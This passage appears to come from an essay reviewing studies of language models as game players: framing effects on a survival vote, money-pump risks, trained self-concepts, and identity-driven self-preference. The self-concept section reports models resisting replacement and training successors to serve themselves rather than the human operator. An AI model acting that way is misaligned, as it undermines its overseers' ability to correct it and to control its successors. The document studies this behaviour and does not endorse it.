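An agent whose selves take turns at random therefore loses out even when nobody manipulates it. Its partner only has to keep making offers and doesn't need to know which self is in charge.

A real model that received both offers in one conversation might detect that the second trade would undo the first. The reversals that Chandramouli and Gernand found came from separate conversations, so they don't show that a model would make both trades in a row. The risk is greatest for a model that handles each offer in a separate session with no record of earlier offers.

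### A vote that depends on the wording

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models on a game in which every voter picks A or B. Those who pick A always survive, and those who pick B die unless enough others also pick B. One prompt says that the model will survive if it chooses A, and that it will die if it chooses B and less than 50% of people do the same. The other says that if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if more than 50% choose B, everyone will survive.

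Each model answered each prompt 20 times, giving 3,280 responses. The models chose B, the cooperative option, in 4.3% of responses to the prompt about individual survival and 68.8% of responses to the prompt about everyone's survival. The 14 Claude models never chose B under the individual wording and never chose A under the cooperative wording, although they refused to choose in more than a quarter of cases. The three Mistral models went from choosing B in 0% of responses to choosing it in 100%. The three DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

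The prompts are nearly equivalent. Only the individual wording covers an exact tie, and only it states outright that A is safe. It also opens by saying that every living human must choose. These differences may account for part of the gap.

The wording could also change what a model expects other voters to do, rather than what it wants. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to choose B, because A is always safe. Someone who also cares about others has a reason to choose B if enough people might do the same, since one more vote could save them all. A prompt that ends with everyone surviving may make B look like the natural choice for a group, which Schelling called a focal point. This explanation doesn't apply to the disease problem, where nobody else is choosing.

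B was much less common in responses with visible reasoning. Under the cooperative wording, the rate was 25.4% with reasoning and 81.1% without. This fits the idea that models can see that A is safe by working through the rules, but the two groups of responses may have come from different models.

Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation makes framing effects larger because agents can't coordinate. They didn't test any agents that could communicate, so their results can't show whether this is true.

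### What the rates mean for a group

Small differences in individual choices can become large differences in a group's result, and this difference was large to begin with. Suppose five agents vote, each choosing B independently at the average rate, with refusals counted as not choosing B. The chance that at least three choose B is

P(majority) = Σ_{k=3}^{5} C(5, *k*) *p*^k (1 − *p*)^(5−*k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of five. With *p* = 0.043 it is about 0.07%, and with *p* = 0.688 it is about 82%.

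Five copies of the same model wouldn't behave like this. The experiment used a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers from one model very similar, and the models differed greatly from each other. In the extreme case where each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, five copies of a randomly chosen model would form a majority for B 4.3% of the time under the individual wording and 68.8% of the time under the cooperative one. The wording would still have a large effect, but cooperation under the individual wording would be about 60 times as likely as the independent calculation implies.

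### One player, a changing player or several

The simplest way to represent a language model in a game is as a single noisy player, with utilities and an error rate that don't depend on the wording. Fitted to all of Wang and Zhang's responses together, this player would choose B 36.5% of the time. A majority of five such players would choose B 26% of the time under either wording, which is badly wrong for both. The noisy player is a better description when the wording barely affects the choice, as with reasoning models on simple lotteries.

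A second approach treats the model as one player whose type depends on the frame. In game theory, a player's type is its private characteristics, such as what it wants. To predict how the model will play, an analyst needs to know which type each frame produces. This is easy for two prompts already tested but hard for a new prompt, unless many frames produce the same few types.

Here the person who writes the prompt assigns the types, which the usual theory leaves to chance, so choosing the words becomes a move in the game. If an opponent could change the wording for two of the five voters from cooperative to individual, the chance of a majority would fall from 82% to 36%, assuming independent choices, and anyone still choosing B would probably die. In a trade, the other side can write its own offers, which makes the money pump possible. The model's owner can reduce the danger by having software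 restate every offer in a standard form before the model sees it, as Zhang and colleagues did with probabilities.

The model could also be several players. This description requires the most information: what each self wants, how the selves reach a decision, and what each expects the others to do. It is useful if the selves plan against each other, as in Schelling's example of the smoker. An experimenter could test for this by telling a model that it will soon see the same contracts described as losses, and offering to block further swaps for a small fee. A model that paid the fee to prevent its own later choice would be acting strategically toward itself.

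Without such behavior, treating the selves as separate players adds assumptions without improving the predictions. Gilg and colleagues also found that personas partly share preference machinery, which is another reason for caution. Wang and Zhang's vote can be modeled with one player whose type depends on the frame.

### Does a copy count as the same player?

If five copies of a model vote, they could be five players or one, depending on whether each copy treats the others as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to draw this boundary in different ways. A set of 1,200 short dialogues taught each version that "I" refers to one thing: its weights (the numbers the network learns in training), its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues explained what counts as the same self and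 when that self ends, but contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

The experimenters then asked about an identical deployment running elsewhere. They also proposed shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to either the identical one or an unrelated one, and asked whether to make an extra copy with no practical benefit. The table shows the average rates across the five models.

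| What "I" refers to | Identical deployment "is me" | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement | Approves extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

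The models' answers about whether a copy "is me" mostly repeat their training, which stated what counts as the same self, but their other answers go beyond what it stated. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace those weights and delete every copy. Yet they usually accepted being shut down if the same weights kept running elsewhere. Resistance to changes in other attributes fell more often than it rose, so the training didn't make models more protective of everything.

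The boundary also affected how models treated their successors. When designing a more capable successor, models without the added training chose 96% of the time to have it follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and they trained the successor to be their own continuation about as often. A player that identifies this way might accept a loss in one game to benefit a copy or a successor in another.

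These are answers to hypothetical questions after a single training run for each version, and no model could copy itself. They do show that the number of players can depend on how the individual is defined. Under Hao and Ho's preference-based definition, a change of preferences produces a different individual, so if loss wording reversed such a model's preferences, a new player would have replaced the original one in the middle of the game. If the individual is defined by its weights instead, the same player would have become inconsistent.

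### How easily can a prompt change the boundary?

A sentence or two in the prompt can also change what a model treats as itself. The LessWrong post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes an experiment in which five models received an identity in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Some of these identities defined the model as its weights, others as a single conversation, a character or a lineage of models. Half of the identities contained deliberate contradictions. Each model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of several identities, including its current one.

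Models generally preferred coherent identities, but in 36 of 48 setups, models already assigned an incoherent identity gave it their highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 favored their assigned identity in all of these setups. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the contradictions, but sometimes kept the identity anyway by setting the contradictory sentences aside. GPT-5.2 was the only model that rated a minimal identity highest overall.

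Some of this may be a preference for leaving things as they are, because GPT-4o and Grok often rated the system prompt highly on the grounds that it was the default. The post also reports no margins of error. Still, if a model endorses a boundary because the prompt supplied it, that is poor evidence that the model had that boundary before.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) showed that an assigned identity can reverse a preference. Models were given a list of positive and negative words and asked to write one of two AI models' names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with good words and "Claude" with bad ones 90% of the time. Through the developer interface, which didn't tell the model what it was, it did so 51% of the time. Adding a line that told the model it was ChatGPT raised the rate to 91%, and telling it instead that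 it was Claude lowered the rate to 0.4%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also favored whichever model it was told it was, with one exception. When told it was GPT, it stopped favoring Gemini over GPT but didn't clearly favor GPT. In further tests, models even favored an invented model called Kingo if the prompt gave them that identity.

Telling models "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make them favor ChatGPT and often pushed them toward its rival, so mentioning a name isn't enough to explain the effect. Lehr and colleagues also told models to be neutral and unbiased, to test whether they were only playing a part, and Gemini's bias didn't change. This makes deliberate role-play less likely, but a model could take on a character without being able to drop its biases on request.

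One rule, "favor whatever I am", produces both rankings because the prompt determines what "I" refers to, so these reversals don't require two selves with opposite tastes. Prospect theory's moving reference point works in much the same way. The reversal isn't a framing effect, though, because telling a model that it is Claude adds false information instead of redescribing the options.

Lehr and colleagues found the same bias when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies connected to their assigned identity. A company that uses a model to compare bids from AI developers should therefore check its system prompt for statements about who made the model.
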